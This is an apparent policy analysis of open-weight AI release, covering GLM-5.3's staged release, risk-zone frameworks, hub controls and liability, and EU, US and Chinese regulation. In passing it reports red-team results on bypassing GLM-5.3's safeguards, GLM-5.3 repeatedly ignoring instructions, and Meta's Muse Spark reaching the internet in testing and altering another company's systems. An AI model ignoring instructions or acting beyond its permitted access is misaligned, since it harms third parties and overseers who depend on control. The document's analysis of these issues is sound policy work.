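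On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably make attacks much more common or severe. Around the same time, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. Whether this release undermined the delay depends on how well the smaller model can hack.

Z.ai published the full model's weights at the end of August. On 17 September CAISI released its assessment, in which it found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. On 29 September Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simulated attackers using simple methods got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the weak safeguards significantly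 increased what malicious hackers could do, and added that defenders could also benefit from the model.

This comparison suits Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. It is also somewhat uneven, because no open-weight developer can impose filters on a downloaded copy. But anyone who doubts the figures for GLM-5.3 can test the public weights.

Other testers have since confirmed that the model is capable. Irregular, an AI security testing company, found that it completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. In an assessment published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor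 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

### What the two-week delay achieved

The clearest benefit went to defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai's disclosure ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to a WIRED article reposted by traeai. But the ledger total counts flaws found, not repaired, and Z.ai could have found many of them before the two weeks began, so the total doesn't measure what the delay added.

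Under Commey's assumed rates, a two-week head start is long enough for only about 9% of defenders to install repairs. Lee and Barry found that GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models on hacking by six to seven months, so defenders with access to those models had already had a much longer head start. Defenders without access gained almost nothing from Z.ai's two-week pause.

The delay doesn't seem to have brought public scrutiny forward. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and its report on GLM-5.3 came about 20 days after that model's weights. The British and American institutes used a shorter gap of 11 days to test Kimi K3 before the planned release, so what happens during a delay probably matters more than its length.

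Z.ai had also said it would use the time to strengthen its controls. If it did, the results were poor by Anthropic's measure. Z.ai may have improved mainly the hosted service, or its training against malicious tasks may never have been very strong. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, write that the weights were released only after safety evaluations were complete, but they give no results. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai missed the weaknesses or found and accepted them.

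Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, knew of no serious attacks publicly attributed to that model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert took this as a point against banning open models, and it does count against predictions of immediate catastrophe. But attackers rarely disclose which model they used, and nobody can monitor downloaded copies, so serious misuse could go unattributed for a long time. Blanco also cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders.

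The delay improved accountability a little. Z.ai told the public that its model was dangerous and why it was waiting, so people could hold it to those statements. It could also have changed its mind about the release during the two weeks. Everyone else had to wait a short time for the weights, and most could use the hosted version before then. That inconvenience is too small to be a strong objection to staged release, but the benefits were also small.

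Thinking Machines Lab proposes a more demanding version, in which a developer widens access only when the evidence from one stage supports moving to the next. The stages might include monitored use through a programming interface, fine-tuning on the developer's own servers and access for vetted defenders. With a date fixed in advance, such as Z.ai's two weeks, a developer can end up releasing the weights before the evidence supports it. Thinking Machines Lab adds that the stages must not be so slow that defenders are practising on outdated models. It has yet to show how it would apply the plan to a model much more dangerous than Inkling.

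### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai organizes these choices into three zones. It applies to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models available, not to smaller releases.

| Zone | What puts a model there | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as released and for versions that others might make from it. | It publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm. |
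| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms take further measures. | It releases the model in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers a hosted version while it considers publishing the weights. |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in biology or hacking. | It suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again. |

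A model can reach the yellow or red zone at a lower released capability if its developer plans to publish the weights. Part of the reason is the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured between models with and without their safeguards. As a simplified rule,

highest acceptable released score = danger level − safety gap

Suppose reviewers decide a score of 50 on a hacking test is too dangerous. A hosted model with reliable safeguards can be released with a score just under 50. If a skilled team could raise an open-weight model's score by 20 points, that model would have to score below 30 as released. Since this gain grew with model size in their tests, the limit should be lower for larger models.

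Tse and colleagues also consider who will use the model and where. Published weights reach every kind of user at once, from people who run the model unchanged to teams with as much money and skill as the original developer. Those users may deploy the model in a hospital or a financial system without the developer knowing. But better software defences, or checks by companies that make DNA to order, would allow a more capable model into the green zone.

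Under the framework, developers weigh these factors together in one overall judgement, without a formula. The framework is therefore adaptable, but two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer that wants to publish will be tempted to choose the more convenient one. The outside audits that the framework recommends for the most capable models would help only if developers let the auditors disagree with them publicly.

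It also leaves out the risk that AI systems escape human control, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse. That may be right, but Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions suggests that developers should at least test for this risk, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Inkling.

### A model that passes today

The hardest case for the framework is a model that looks acceptable at release and becomes dangerous once other people build on it. GLM-5.2 is a good example, although the framework came too late to apply to it. Z.ai published its weights on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February, and described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. Less than two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was built on the same base model and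 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

Z.ai did this work itself, but an outsider with enough money could have trained the public weights of GLM-5.2 in a similar way, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. They would have needed many suitable training exercises, a data centre and skilled staff. The framework explicitly includes attackers with resources comparable to a developer's, so what they could achieve should count.

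If reviewers had set the danger level at 50% on ExploitBench, GLM-5.2's score of 24.4% would have appeared to leave a margin of more than 25 points. Z.ai's further training used up that margin in about two months. To catch this in June, a reviewer would have had to train the model almost as well as Z.ai later did, or predict the result, which Z.ai says surprised its own engineers.

The framework recommends several measures, each of which helps somewhat. It tells developers to consider what versions others might make, and to simulate attacks by people who retrain the model. These simulations can show what known methods achieve today, but they can miss better training methods invented later. The framework also calls for new tests after any important change to a model's training, design or tools. Under this rule, Z.ai would have to test GLM-5.3, but someone outside the company who modifies GLM-5.2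 may never tell anyone. Periodic reviews of the overall trend can make the limits stricter for future models, but they don't affect models already published.

A developer could leave a wider margin and publish only models that would stay below the danger level even after a large, unexpected improvement. In the example, a margin of 25 points was too small and one of 35 would have been enough. But a rule that strict would also hold back many models that nobody would have misused, and people who could have used them would lose out. The right margin depends on how fast training methods improve and how bad the possible harm is, so it should probably be wider for biology than for most kinds of hacking.

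One argument for caution doesn't depend on predicting any of this. A developer that keeps a model hosted can publish the weights later, when defences have improved or a comparable model is already available, but it can't take them back once they are public. Tse and colleagues say that if others turn a green model into a red one, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, including the hubs that distribute the altered copies and the companies that run them.

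## What hubs, modifiers and lawmakers can do after release

After a developer publishes a model's weights, hubs control much of the distribution, modifiers control the copies they make, and deployers control how the model is used in their products and services. Governments can impose duties on any of these parties they can find.

### Hubs can slow copying but not reverse it

Hugging Face lets an uploader "gate" a model, so that people must log in, share their contact details and accept the terms before downloading it. The uploader can approve requests one by one or automatically. Automatic approval does little more than collect email addresses, and some of those are false. *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggests a stricter version for the most advanced models, in which only researchers with checked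 credentials could download them. UK Biobank restricts access to its medical data in this way.

A gate works only if everyone it lets through keeps the files private. If each of *n* approved users has a chance *p* of passing them on, and they act independently, the chance that the model gets out is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each approved user has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is 5% with 50 users and 63% with 1,000. Restricting access can therefore protect a small research programme fairly well, but a programme that small gives up most of what people want from open weights. Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, and someone shared the weights publicly about a week later.

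Checking uploaders' identities gives an injured person someone to question, although it doesn't prevent copying. A hub could keep the name private and disclose it only to a court. The checks burden people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a researcher living under a repressive government, and anyone determined to hide can borrow an identity or use another hub.

A hub could also require uploaders to name a model's parents, although the simulation by Xu and colleagues suggests that such a rule achieves little unless the hub enforces it widely. The hub often holds the files of both parent and derivative, and a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, so software can compare them and flag a false or missing entry. Someone who wants to disguise a model can make the comparison harder.

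A hub's strongest power is removing a model, but this affects only the hub's own pages. The hub can also block identical uploads by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, but changing a single weight or quantising the model changes the hash. CFG points out that copies also spread through mirrors, torrents and other peer-to-peer networks. No company can delete those copies.

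MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a ban on dangerous models would still be worthwhile. Most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to US law. A ban would drive the models underground, where ordinary businesses would not look for them.

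This is convincing for casual users and for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but much less so for a model that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that servers and companies outside US jurisdiction are the real gap, and proposes that the US close it by cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons.

### Responsibility that follows control

A common principle for long supply chains is that each party should answer for harm it could have foreseen and prevented while it controlled the model. The developer would answer for the original training and tests, the modifier for the changes, and the deployer for choosing the model and deciding what to use it for.

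A merged model with an anonymous maker is a hard case for accountability. Suppose three models descend from the same original: a general assistant from a large company, a university's medical version, and a version with its safeguards removed. An anonymous user averages their weights and uploads the result without documentation. A small software firm builds it into an app for care homes, and the app recommends a dangerous dose that injures a resident.

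Because the parent models' weights are public, investigators can put the same question to each of them. If the university's model recommends the same dose, the fault probably began there. If none of the parents does, the merge probably created the fault, because averaging weights does not average behaviour and a merged model can make mistakes that none of its parents makes.

| Party | What it controlled | What it should answer for |
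|---|---|---|
| The large company | Training and testing of the assistant | Faults already in its model, and false claims about it |
| The university | The medical training | Faults in its version, and false claims about it |
| The person who removed the safeguards | That change | Harm the safeguards would have prevented |
| The anonymous merger | The choice of parents and the decision to publish | New faults, and the lack of tests and documentation |
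| The hub | What uploaders must disclose | Ignoring warnings about the model, if it received any |
| The software firm | The choice of model, the tests, the app's instructions | Trusting an undocumented model with doses |

The software firm should compensate the resident first. It could have tested the model or chosen another, and it was the only party still in control when the injury happened. It could then try to recover money from the others, though it would get nothing from the anonymous person who merged the models. This is harsh on a small firm, but firms that expect to bear such losses have a reason to insist on documented models. As a result, careful hobbyists who publish under a pseudonym would lose users.

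The principle works here because an identifiable business stood between the model and the patient. If the resident had run the merged model on a home computer, there would be no business to pay compensation. If a criminal had used it to hurt someone, the criminal would be responsible, but the police would have to find them. Assigning responsibility according to control therefore works much better for commercial use than for the deliberate misuse that worries critics most.

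Developers can use contracts to shift some of the burden to modifiers. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide from the law firm Orrick, lists possible licence terms, including a right to audit modifiers and requirements that they supply documentation and cover any fines their breaches cause. Such terms suit companies that know each other, as Moonshot and Cursor's hosting partner did. They are of little use against anonymous modifiers, and Orrick warns that they could cause problems for open-source licences under EU law.

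### What the EU exempts, and when the exemption ends

The EU's AI Act has explicit rules for open models. Its duties for general-purpose models apply only to the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a first upload to a public hub can put a model on the market, even free of charge, and the provider is the developer who uploads it, not the hub. A model counts as on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, which may exclude many hobbyists. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

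A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, exempts open-source models from two documentation duties. A separate article exempts their foreign providers from appointing a representative in the EU. Both exemptions end if the model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could widely affect the EU market.

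| Duty | Ordinary provider | Exempt open-source provider | Open-source provider of a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
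| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain scale. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to models. K2.5 has a better case because the extra paragraph in its licence requires only a prominent credit, although that requirement also depends on scale.

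A developer can take safety measures without losing the exemption. Under the guidelines, it may verify users' identities, provided that this does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country. It may also place proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights. But if the developer collects personal data for any purpose other than the model's security, the Commission treats that as a form of payment.

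The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Doubling this to allow for the earlier training of its base model still leaves it below the threshold. K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active weights and would reach the threshold after only 16 trillion tokens, so it very probably exceeds the limit. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

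A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than presumed. Its safeguards count only as ways of reducing the risk, not as grounds for contesting the classification. This rule makes sense for open weights because other people can remove the safeguards.

Some of the extra duties fit open models badly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But a developer can't observe what happens on other people's machines, and protecting the model against theft serves no purpose once the weights are public. The duties to test the model and reduce its risks are more useful because a developer can carry them out before release.

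### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses computing power as an indication. The modifier normally becomes a provider if

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider has to document only its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the heavier duties apply.

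Cursor would probably count as a provider under this test. It says about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2 went into the base model. The other three-quarters is about three times what the base model used, or nine times the limit.

The anonymous merger in the care-home example would almost certainly fall below the limit, because averaging weights requires no training. So would most people who strip out a model's refusals. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, drawing on their experience of advising companies. They note that a change that takes little computing can greatly alter a model's risks. The one-third limit is only an indication, so the Commission could still classify such a person as a provider. But its *General FAQ* treats the limit as decisive and says that most modifiers will not have a provider's duties.

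Another rule could delay enforcement. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider makes from the same large training run as a single model. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and later built K2.5 on the same base. K2.5 may therefore also have until August 2027, although its further training on 15 trillion tokens could count as a separate large training run.

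A foreign developer can avoid a provider's duties under EU law by clearly barring people from distributing or using its model in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. This keeps someone accountable, but that company would have to document training it did not carry out.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An order to restrict access could stop a provider from distributing more copies, but not existing copies from running. The Commission also has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

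A new EU ban addresses a harm to which open models have clearly contributed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that companies may no longer offer AI systems in the EU without reasonable measures to prevent users from making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers AI systems, and under the Act a model is only one part of a system and needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become one. The ban should therefore apply to a company that sells an image-making app, but may not apply to someone who publishes only the weights.

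### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts as deployment. According to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*, California requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

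Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An audit can establish whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but an annual audit could find a failure months after open weights are released, when nobody can undo it.

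Meta, Google and Amazon publish weights and easily exceed $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which New York's duties and California's heaviest ones begin. Many smaller developers fall below that level, however capable their models are. California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. By the earlier estimate, a model with as many active weights as K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold. Later training also counts toward the threshold, but the best open-weight model may still fall outside the law.

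A state can pass rules for any model that people use there, but it has little power over a foreign developer with no staff or property in the United States. Even when a state can enforce its rules, the reporting deadlines suit hosted models better, because they start when the developer discovers an incident, and the developer may never discover one involving a downloaded copy.

### Washington and Beijing

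As of early December 2026, three proposals in Congress would let the US government block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. For open weights, when the government can act matters more than how strong its powers are, because acting after publication can stop only further official distribution. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, early enough to keep the weights from being published. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could find a problem before the weights were public.

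MacCarthy wrote in August that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review, about which little is public, apparently excluded open models. During testing, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. Excluding open models would be odd, because a decision to publish weights doesn't make such behaviour less likely. The coverage may since have widened a little. Reuters reported on 3 December that Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, were among six companies that had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

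Reviewers can test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a response to some people's view that reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy's response, that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, is weaker.

The Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November 2026. They called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Their objection is therefore to the models' origin, since a criminal could just as easily download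 an American open-weight model with the same hacking ability.

A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts would also depend on knowing which models each product contains, and a contractor could break it unknowingly. The report names the maker of Cursor as an example. Customers learned that its Composer 2 was built on the Chinese model Kimi only because outsiders noticed.

Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes such restrictions. It compares them to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, which it says have raised prices, reduced choice and left other markets to Chinese companies. The warning about cost is fair, but the comparison leaves out security, the chairs' main concern. Brookings says people who raise security concerns offer little or no evidence.

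China's government has also drafted controls, which would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft of 16 October 2026 covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

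The exemption covers technology that is already public, which nobody can recall. Licensing new releases could matter more, because officials could intervene before a Chinese developer publishes weights. They might ask for safety tests, and the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. They could also use licensing to protect Chinese companies or put pressure on other countries. Strict licensing could reduce the supply of powerful open models more than any American law could, because most of the strongest ones are Chinese.

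### Three ways to change incentives

Liability, legal protection and public money change what developers gain or lose by publishing, so they may influence developers that no specific rule covers.

| Measure | Cost to availability | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | High if developers must pay for everything done with altered copies, lower if they pay only for carelessness | Anonymous uploaders, developers with few assets, foreign companies with no property within reach |
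| Protection from antitrust law in exchange for tested open releases | Probably negative, since more models would become public | Laboratories that don't want the protection |
| Public purchasing and funding | Little for private users, though public bodies may have less choice | Developers that don't need public money |

**Liability.** Making developers pay for harm increases the share of it that they take into account. In the earlier example based on Commey's formula, publishing earned a developer 10 units and caused 50 units of harm, so the developer would publish if it counted less than a fifth of the harm. If courts made it pay for 30% of the harm, it would owe 15 units in damages, 5 more than it earned from publishing, so it would keep the model hosted.

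Liability can also deter releases that would benefit society overall. Suppose the same release, which earns its developer 10 units and causes 50 units of harm, also gave other people benefits worth 60. Society would gain 20 units (10 + 60 − 50), but a developer that had to pay for all the harm and received nothing for the benefits to others would lose 40 and refuse to publish. Developers of hosted models face this problem too, but open-weight developers usually collect less of the value they create.

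Under a negligence rule, developers would pay only if they had failed to take reasonable care, for example by publishing a very capable model without testing what a skilled user could extract from it. This would give them a reason to test their models without discouraging them from releasing those that passed. The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For open-weight models, a developer's liability would depend largely on whether an altered copy still counted as its model.

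Liability is also limited by what a developer owns. A start-up with assets of 5 units can't lose more than 5, even if its model causes 50 units of harm. Required insurance could fix this for companies within the law's reach, but it would keep out small developers that can't afford the premiums.

A safe harbour protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes one for competition law, not for injuries that models cause. The leading laboratories could cooperate on security and on preventing distillation without fear of antitrust cases. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation.

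The laboratories seem to want this protection. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that antitrust worries prevent them from cooperating on security risks. It also reports that employees often cite the caution of their companies' lawyers. The proposal therefore offers the laboratories something valuable in exchange for some control.

It would also make testing a condition of openness without reducing the number of open models, which few other measures achieve. But a public schedule pressures evaluators to approve a model on time, and the protection could help the largest companies cooperate in ways that harm smaller ones.

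Moonshot or Z.ai would have little reason to take the deal, because American antitrust law doesn't prevent them from publishing. The proposal might still affect them indirectly. If good American models were free, fewer companies would build on Chinese ones and the tested models would gain users, though attackers could still choose the least restricted models.

CFG wants European governments to use some of their roughly €2 trillion in annual purchasing to support open-weight developers. Public bodies would choose between equally capable products by preferring the one with a published safety evaluation. CFG does not want them to buy open models that are clearly worse than closed ones. That limits the proposal, because CFG estimates that Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems.

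Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise to pay for open-weight models that do not exist yet. It would publish criteria for performance and safety, and pay any American developer whose model met them. The government would pay only on delivery and would not own shares in the company. The offer attracts a developer if

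chance of success × payment > cost − other expected income

If a model costs $3 billion to build, has a 50% chance of meeting the criteria, and will earn an expected $1 billion from other sources whether or not it meets them, the payment must exceed $4 billion for the developer to expect a profit. This helps explain why Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. Hedlin also proposes that some agencies prefer secure American open models, and suggests that closed laboratories sell open-weight developers the right to train on closed models' outputs.

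The money could pay for work that the market rewards poorly, such as filtering training data or developing safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Hedlin argues that the United States could then share the methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. But the evidence that such safeguards work is still weak. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train for the government's tests, so the tests would have to change often or stay private.

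Public money can make safer models more common and more attractive to ordinary users, but it can't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model or prevent an attacker from choosing one. Liability could discourage dangerous releases, but mainly by companies with enough money to be worth suing. A developer's own government has the most direct influence over a well-funded developer beyond the reach of American and European courts, which makes China's licensing decisions especially important.
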